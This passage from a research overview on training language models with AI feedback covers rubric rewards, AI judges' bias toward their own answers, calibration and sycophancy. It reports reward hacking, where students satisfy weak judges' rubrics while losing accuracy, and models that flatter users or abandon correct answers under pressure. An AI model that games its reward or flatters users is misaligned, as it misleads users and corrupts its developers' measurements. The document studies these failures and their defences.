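Here p is the labelling model's probability that a particular person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average probability from several other models. If both are 0.9, s is 0.09. If p is 0.9 but μ is 0.3, s is 0.57, and the comparison is a good candidate for a human label. The method can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. In tests on simulated people with synthetic preferences, using true labels for 20% of comparisons recovered 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels and training on true ones.

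Human labels therefore help most on comparisons where the AI label is unreliable and the models show uncertainty. Neither predictor can detect a mistake that all the models make confidently. If every model prefers a flattering answer, s is low and no person reviews the pair. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a sample of the most confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data.

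### What the people were allowed to look up

Human labels can also improve the AI's labelling directly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed checking. People labelled a small "gold" set. AI judges labelled a much larger set, and for each new pair their prompt included similar gold pairs with the human verdicts. After each of eight rounds, the researchers tested a reward model against the gold labels and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. A final stage without people extended the labelling to tens of millions of pairs.

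The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, outscored every earlier open reward model, including some with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, so the quantity of data does not explain the result.

In a test of one round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points. The researchers then varied what the human labellers had to work with:

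| What the human labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Labellers who only read the two answers were hardly more useful than the AI judges. Most of the benefit appeared when labellers had to look up facts and have code run before deciding. This suggests that much of the value of a good human label comes from external checks. An AI judge with the same tools might close part of the gap, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one. They didn't allow labellers to rely entirely on a model, and a person made the final decision.

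### Scoring against a checklist

Another way to help an AI judge is to give it a rubric, a checklist written for one prompt that can specify what a good answer contains. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the marks become the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety work similarly, but use a fixed set of propositions about refusals and tone.

In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The table paraphrases five of the example's ten criteria, adds illustrative weights, and scores an invented answer.

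| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names exactly five artefacts | 1.0 | Yes |
| Takes each from a different culture and period | 1.0 | No |
| Describes the historical significance of each | 1.0 | Yes |
| Describes what is mysterious about each | 1.0 | Yes |
| Avoids irrelevant detail | 0.3 | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 3.0 / 4.3, or about 0.70.

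*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written criteria on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question after seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was then trained on scores based on those criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the best version did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's plain 1–10 scores. It also did up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. A single generic checklist for all questions worked poorly.

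One experiment compared rubrics by people with rubrics by models:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A model can apparently write the checklist as well as a person can if it has a reference answer. Without one, the score dropped by about four points. In this setting, the useful human contribution was expertise about the question, and it didn't matter much whether a person or a model turned that expertise into criteria.

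### Gaming the checklist

The HealthBench figures may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A student that had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would score well on both. The multiple-choice gain is more reliable because those questions have known answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a gain is real in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Gunjal's team, they work at Scale AI, which sells training data. They trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had three much stronger models from different companies mark the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the small model newly satisfied according to its judge and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. On medical questions, this share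 rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. For instance, they gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, or accepted a point that the answer only implied.

The more serious failure occurred when the judge applied the rubric fairly well. When the three strong models graded with the rubric, they preferred the student trained under the better judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained student's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

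The probable cause is that rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes more than they penalise what is wrong with it. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. It is easy to list what an answer should contain but hard to list every way it could be wrong. The museum rubric has the same gap. Its strict rules require five artefacts with histories and mysteries, and an answer that invented all five could satisfy them.

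These verdicts all come from models, and each configuration had only one training run. However, AI judges usually favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter originals.

Researchers have proposed several defences. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the student's probability of producing those answers fell when the rubric was removed. The drop was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the strong models' scores peaked, whereas the weak training judge's scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes any particular criterion harder to exploit but can't penalise faults the rubric omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.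 Where some questions have checkable answers, developers can also combine rewards for correct answers with rubric rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which this combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

### Why laboratories still buy human labels

Leading companies still buy human labels and treat them as a competitive advantage, which is odd if AI labels are as good as Google's experiment suggests. NVIDIA is one of the more open companies about this. According to Lambert, it has trained recent Nemotron models on a mix of AI feedback and human preference data from Scale AI. Anthropic uses Claude's own rankings of answers for at least some of its preference data.

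Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to settle, and the fact that a company pays for human labels is poor evidence that they are worth the price. The academic studies and the laboratories are probably comparing different things. Google's experiment used a small student model and existing datasets of mostly routine tasks, and the judge could see the whole post when assessing a summary of it. Laboratories train models that few judges can outperform, on problems where a wrong answer may look right. They can also buy better human labels than a crowdworker's quick choice between two answers, and the Skywork results suggest that label quality matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues say that in fields such as medicine and law, trained human experts following strict policies should remain the standard.

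Lambert says that human data may also give finer control over how a model behaves in a real product and help shape its personality, but that no one has studied either possibility. He also knows of no study of the right balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and to expect to add human feedback as their operation grows.

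## Do AI judges favour answers like their own?

AI judges mostly do favour answers like their own. When a language model ranks its own answer alongside answers by other models, it usually places its own higher than the other models do, even if it isn't told who wrote each one. This self-preference bias varies greatly in size from judge to judge, and a weaker form of it benefits related models. A student model trained with such a judge risks learning the judge's habits along with whatever the judge gets right.

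### Why a win rate can't measure the bias

An AI judge that picks its own answer over a rival's 90% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate assessment of the answers' quality.

One remedy is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had several models answer the same questions and rank all the answers. For each model they then calculated

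bias = average rank its answer gets from the other judges − rank it gives its own answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model places its answer higher than the others do. Suppose eight models take part. Model A ranks its own answer 2nd, and the other seven rank it 3rd, 4th, 3rd, 5th, 4th, 2nd and 7th, which averages 4. A's bias is 4 − 2 = 2 places. Model B ranks its own answer 1st, six of the others agree, and one ranks it 2nd, so B's bias is about 0.14 places. A win rate would make B look more biased than A, because B prefers its own answer to all seven others, while A prefers its own to only six.

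The outside judges are models too, so this formula measures disagreement with a panel, and A could be right while the panel is wrong. Tasks with known answers avoid that problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at work that had failed an automatic test and counted how often a judge passed it anyway:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

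A judge that passes 12% of its own failed answers and 8% of other models' failed answers has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that passes 12% of both has a ratio of 1, so it is lenient but not biased toward its own answers.

A third approach uses pairs of equally good answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers score 9.25 and 9.375 out of 10. If a model keeps choosing its own answer in such pairs, quality is unlikely to be the reason. Yang and colleagues also subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that don't involve the judge's own answers. But their quality scores come from two other models, so they can't rule out tastes that those models share.

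### Early findings and doubts

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced language models as judges in 2023, reported that the judges favoured their own answers. Two explanations followed in 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues instead proposed that familiarity was the cause, after finding that judges overrate text they can easily predict (text with low perplexity).

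*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work by researchers who doubted how much of the effect was real. One team argued that strong models prefer their own answers largely because those answers are better. Another attributed about 90% of the measured bias to uncertainty, since a judge that can't assess a hard question makes many mistakes, including some in its own favour. Newer studies need to address both objections.

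### The same medical answers, ranked by eight judges

Ansari and colleagues took 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical question service. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were anonymous and shown in random order. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight judges showed this bias, and the table gives five of them. The ranks can be recovered from the published win rates, because an answer that beats a share w of its seven rivals has an average rank of 1 + 7(1 − w).

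| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate but only a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's bias. Opus looks slightly better in this comparison than it should, because the other judges already ranked its answers about 2nd. It could therefore raise them by at most one place, and it came close to that limit.

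Scores can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher because it marked other models' answers down even more.

The bias doesn't seem to come from the grading criteria. When the judges ranked 100 of the questions without a rubric, the bias still averaged 1.26 places. Medical specialty made no clear difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The main weakness in this evidence is that physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's disagreement with the panel could turn out to be good judgment, though it would be odd if all eight models judged only their own answers correctly.

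Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Quality is a less likely explanation for this preference, since the human work was better. However, the finding doesn't show whether the models favour their own answers in particular or machine-written text in general.

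### Grading against objective criteria

AI judges can favour their own answers even when the criterion is yes-or-no. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes. Most judges wrongly accepted their own failed code more often than failed code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1.

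GPT-5 judged the code correctly 97% of the time, so it probably passed very few failures by unrelated models. That small denominator would make its ratio large. Strong models also tend to fail only on hard problems, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, whereas the ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to about 1.1 in the hardest one.

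The remaining preference may come from the judge repeating its own mistakes rather than from favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code for the wrong problem, and it may well misread the problem in the same way when it grades the code. The effect on training is much the same as that of favouritism, because the judge rewards the mistakes it would make itself.

Grading medical conversations was more subjective. On HealthBench, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4.6 points too high out of 100, relative to a vote of five judges and after adjusting for its general strictness. The small model Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no such bias. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that penalise faults. Rubrics that reward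 including content more than they penalise errors are easy to game, but adding penalties to fix this could increase self-preference.

The bias was much stronger when judges chose between two answers, as they do for preference labels, than when they applied a rubric or gave a score.

### Relatives

A developer can prevent a model from favouring its own answers by using a different model as the judge, but the judge may still be related to the model that wrote them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders. This produced 9,312 verdicts, and no model judged its own answers.

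The obvious calculation is again the wrong one. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, which looks like a bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%, which looks like no bias at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Compared with the other three judges' verdicts on the same answers, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points:

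- Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others.
- Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. On the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed, the effect did not change when human verdicts were added as a control for quality. The annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so this check would miss small differences in quality. The models are also several generations old.

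A bias of a few points is enough to change results. When one judge on a four-judge panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

### Style or a name?

In the medical study, hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers made almost no difference to the judges' bias. Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 questions, this time naming the model that wrote each answer. The bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without, so the judges were evidently responding to something in the text.

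Predictability is a good candidate explanation for why judges favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to each word fragment of an answer. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for answers from other families. Adjusting for perplexity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since something else could both make text easier for the judge to predict and lead the judge to rate it higher.

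Chae and colleagues removed writing style by having ten models choose story elements instead of producing text. Each model picked 20 items from a ready-made list of 200, thirty times over. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet when the models rated one another's selections blind, self-preference was close to zero on average, after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Some judges still favoured their own selections, while others marked them down. Together with the medical results, this suggests that much of the bias seen in blind tests depends on how an answer is written.

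Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own" or by "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, whoever had made the selection. The effect on overall ratings of research proposals was smaller. These results don't necessarily conflict with the medical study, which showed model names, because a judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself and may be biased for or against the other names. It is still better not to tell a judge that it is looking at its own work, as pipelines for self-criticism and revision often do.

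### Mistakes that judges share

Similarity between models matters even without a family connection. To measure it, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities.

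They then had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

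Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, panels such as Kohli's, whose nine judges amounted to about two independent votes, will become even less useful.

Judges share a preference for longer answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher on average, after allowing for who wrote it. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can contain more useful detail.

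In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three AI judges and 151 people rated how verbose 25 models were, with verbosity defined as adding disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody had asked for. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. No judge rated models from its own company, so self-preference can't explain the difference.

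The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Few people rated each model, and the reliability of their verbosity ratings was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that a second group of raters produced the same ordering. The usual correction for such noise is to divide the correlation, 0.44, by the square root of the reliability, which gives about 0.79. So people may follow length almost as closely as the judges do once the raters' random errors average out. Contreras is still right to warn, more generally, that checking whether judges agree with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

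### How a judge's taste becomes a student's habit

Preference training builds the judge's bias towards its own style into the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge picks the one in its own style 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to give that style a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points. An answer in another style must then be 0.4 points better in other respects to earn the same reward.

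In most preference training, the student writes both answers, so the judge has none of its own to favour. It can still favour whichever answer is closer to what it would have written. This bias can have more effect when the candidates come from several models, or when the judge is also the teacher whose answers the student imitates.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied that last case in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students two at a time. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the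 average is 50% and the score is 12 / 50, or 24%.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one base model and 27.9% with another. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Because the score only compares the two judges, this may mean that neither was biased or that both favoured the same kinds of answers.

The effect weakened as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant:

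| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when the student imitated the teacher's answers and 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on the teacher's preference labels. One reason may be that preference labels only rank answers of the kind the student already writes, while imitation exposes it to the teacher's whole style. This drawback of imitation is easy to miss, because imitation did as well as or better than adding AI preference labels in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. Leakage also rose with the share of teacher-written answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

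The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, so the bias doesn't require recognition. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the students do pick up their teacher's style. In a repeat of the test with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting had a similar effect.

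A developer who uses one model as both teacher and judge will therefore overestimate the student's progress. It is less clear whether the bias grows over many rounds of training. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to make students exploit their judge sooner, but they haven't tested this.

### Which fixes work

Swapping the order of the answers addresses a separate problem, which is that many judges favour whichever answer comes first. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. Indecision alone can't explain so many reversals. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

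Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict reverses after the answers swap places removes the position bias, but it also discards any sign of family bias in that pair. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family lift was 21 points instead of 6.7. The consistent pairs are a selected group, so 21 is not a better estimate, but a low figure from an unstable judge is still weak evidence that its family bias is small.

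Mixed panels of judges reduce the bias more. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of eight judges whose ranks are averaged, its bias moves its own answer by about 0.37 places (2.94 / 8) instead of 2.94. Leaving out the judge that wrote the answer removes that remaining bias, though related models may remain on the panel. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a vote among judges from five model families lowered self-preference without eliminating it, and including good judges helped more than including diverse ones. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree also reduced the bias. Neither panels nor dropping criteria helps with mistakes the judges share, because the judges agree in those cases.

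Debiasing a single judge has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict. They also measured the bias in 20 models and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, so we can't rely on better models to solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

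Li and colleagues compared several fixes for this bias on pairs of answers that people had labelled. GPT-4 judged answers from models trained on its output. The bias score was the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the model trained on its output, minus the percentage in which it wrongly preferred the other model, so zero means no bias.

| Fix | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
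| Different instructions to the judge | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on a separate held-out set | 7.3 |

Removing style helped in the other experiment, but paraphrasing failed in this one, so rewriting answers is not yet a reliable remedy. Measuring the bias on separate examples and then correcting the verdicts for it worked best.

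Human labels are a natural basis for such a correction, and the number needed depends on how small a bias the developer wants to detect. Among pairs that people consider equally good, an unbiased judge should pick its own answer half the time. A developer needs roughly 2.6 / d² comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting a departure of d from one half. Detecting that a judge picks its own answer 65% of the time takes about 120 comparisons. Detecting a bias of 6.7 points, the average family lift, takes nearly 600, and detecting Llama's 3.4 points takes more than 2,200. At $1 to $10 a label, detecting these two smaller biases would cost between about $600 and $22,000, and more if the labels are noisy. Developers also have to repeat the test when they change the judge, because in the medical study the bias depended far more on the judge model than on the question's subject.

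## Can model-generated data teach honesty?

A biased AI judge can still grade an answer fairly if it is given the correct one. Honesty training depends on correct answers more than harmlessness or helpfulness training does, because a false answer can be polite, fluent and apparently useful. An honest model gets its facts right and is as confident as its accuracy warrants (calibration). It also avoids sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth, and it reports truthfully on its own conduct. A model can write training data for all four properties, but something other than the model has to establish which examples are true.

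### Checking facts against a source

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) produced preference labels for accuracy without human labellers. A model generates several answers to a question, and an automatic fact-checker compares the claims in each answer with a reference source. If two biographies of the same chemist each contain 20 claims, and an encyclopedia supports 16 in the first and 11 in the second, the first becomes the preferred answer. Another version replaces the reference with the model's own confidence, estimated from how consistently it answers. If the model learned the chemist's birth year in training, it will tend to give the same year every time instead of several different ones.

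Training on such pairs cut the rate of false claims from Llama models by more than 50% in biographies and by 20–30% in answers to medical questions, and it did better than conventional RLHF. Checking claims against a reference is safer than relying on the model's confidence, though, because a model can be as confident in a misconception as in a fact.

If the reward is only the share of claims that are supported, a model can score well by claiming little. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses both precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, and recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose a question has 20 relevant facts. An answer with four true, relevant claims has perfect precision but a recall of only 20%. An answer with 16 claims, 14 of them true and relevant, has a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 70%,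 and most readers would prefer it. The method prepares a checklist of facts and a reward model for truthfulness in advance to avoid searches during training. It ties the reward to verified knowledge that the original model already had.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is stricter. It retrieves documents relevant to an answer and gives a reward of 1 if the documents support everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, so one unsupported claim lowers the reward as much as twenty. A penalty for moving away from the original model helps preserve its correct answers, and on short questions the model should learn to say so when it lacks the answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards long answers for covering the points on a rubric, which draws on a reference document if one exists.

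Such training has become more important because reinforcement learning for reasoning can make models fabricate more information. *From Refuse to Richness* cites several studies in which reasoning models fabricated more than comparable non-reasoning models, despite doing better on their tasks. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that mistakes accumulate over a long chain of thought. It proposes verifying short answers directly and checking the claims in long ones against search results.

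Comparing a claim with a text is much easier than knowing whether the claim is true, so a fairly weak AI judge can do it. The main weakness is that some true claims may not be supported by any document. If a true claim about an obscure village has no support, training will discourage the model from making it.

### Rewarding well-placed doubt

A model that earns a reward only for right answers learns to guess when it is unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward then subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

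reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, even though its confidence is perfectly accurate, whereas an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence.

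Later methods keep the same basic rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score in fine-tuning and proves that a model scores best by stating the available confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an equivalent reward by averaging over all levels of risk a user might accept. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

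None of these methods requires a person to label the model's answers, but they all require c. If an AI judge supplies it and shares some of the student's misconceptions, the judge might mark 85% of the answers as correct when only 70% are. The student would then get the highest reward by stating 85% confidence, and would learn to be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. On other questions, such as whether a business will survive its first year, developers have to hope that the calibration carries over, or wait for the outcome.

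### Where sycophancy comes from

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether human preference labels encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A statistical model was then fitted to predict people's choices from these features. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

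The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned about helpfulness from human labels, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

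Even a mild preference for agreement can grow during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing gets a reward one point higher than correcting the user. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. If correcting the user is rewarded more, training makes the model less sycophantic.

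Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The model did well on automatic evaluations, none of which specifically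 tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. So human feedback, in the form of user ratings, probably contributed to a fault that expert testers had seen signs of.

Newer evidence also suggests that who gives the feedback matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that people preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward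 agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak support for the conjecture.

### Removing people doesn't remove flattery

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Earlier work also suggests that supervised fine-tuning contributes to sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning Google's smallest PaLM model to follow instructions made it repeat users' opinions 26%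 more often.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may matter more than human preferences. But their experiment can't rule out human labels as a cause of sycophancy, because at least two of the three models learned their preferences mainly from model-generated data. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from stronger models that had been through preference training themselves. Some of the sycophancy could therefore have started with human labels and reached the new models through this data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

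Model-generated preference data can also make sycophancy worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. In some of its training pairs, a large Qwen model's answer was automatically labelled as better than a tiny model's. The large model gave up correct answers under pressure 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

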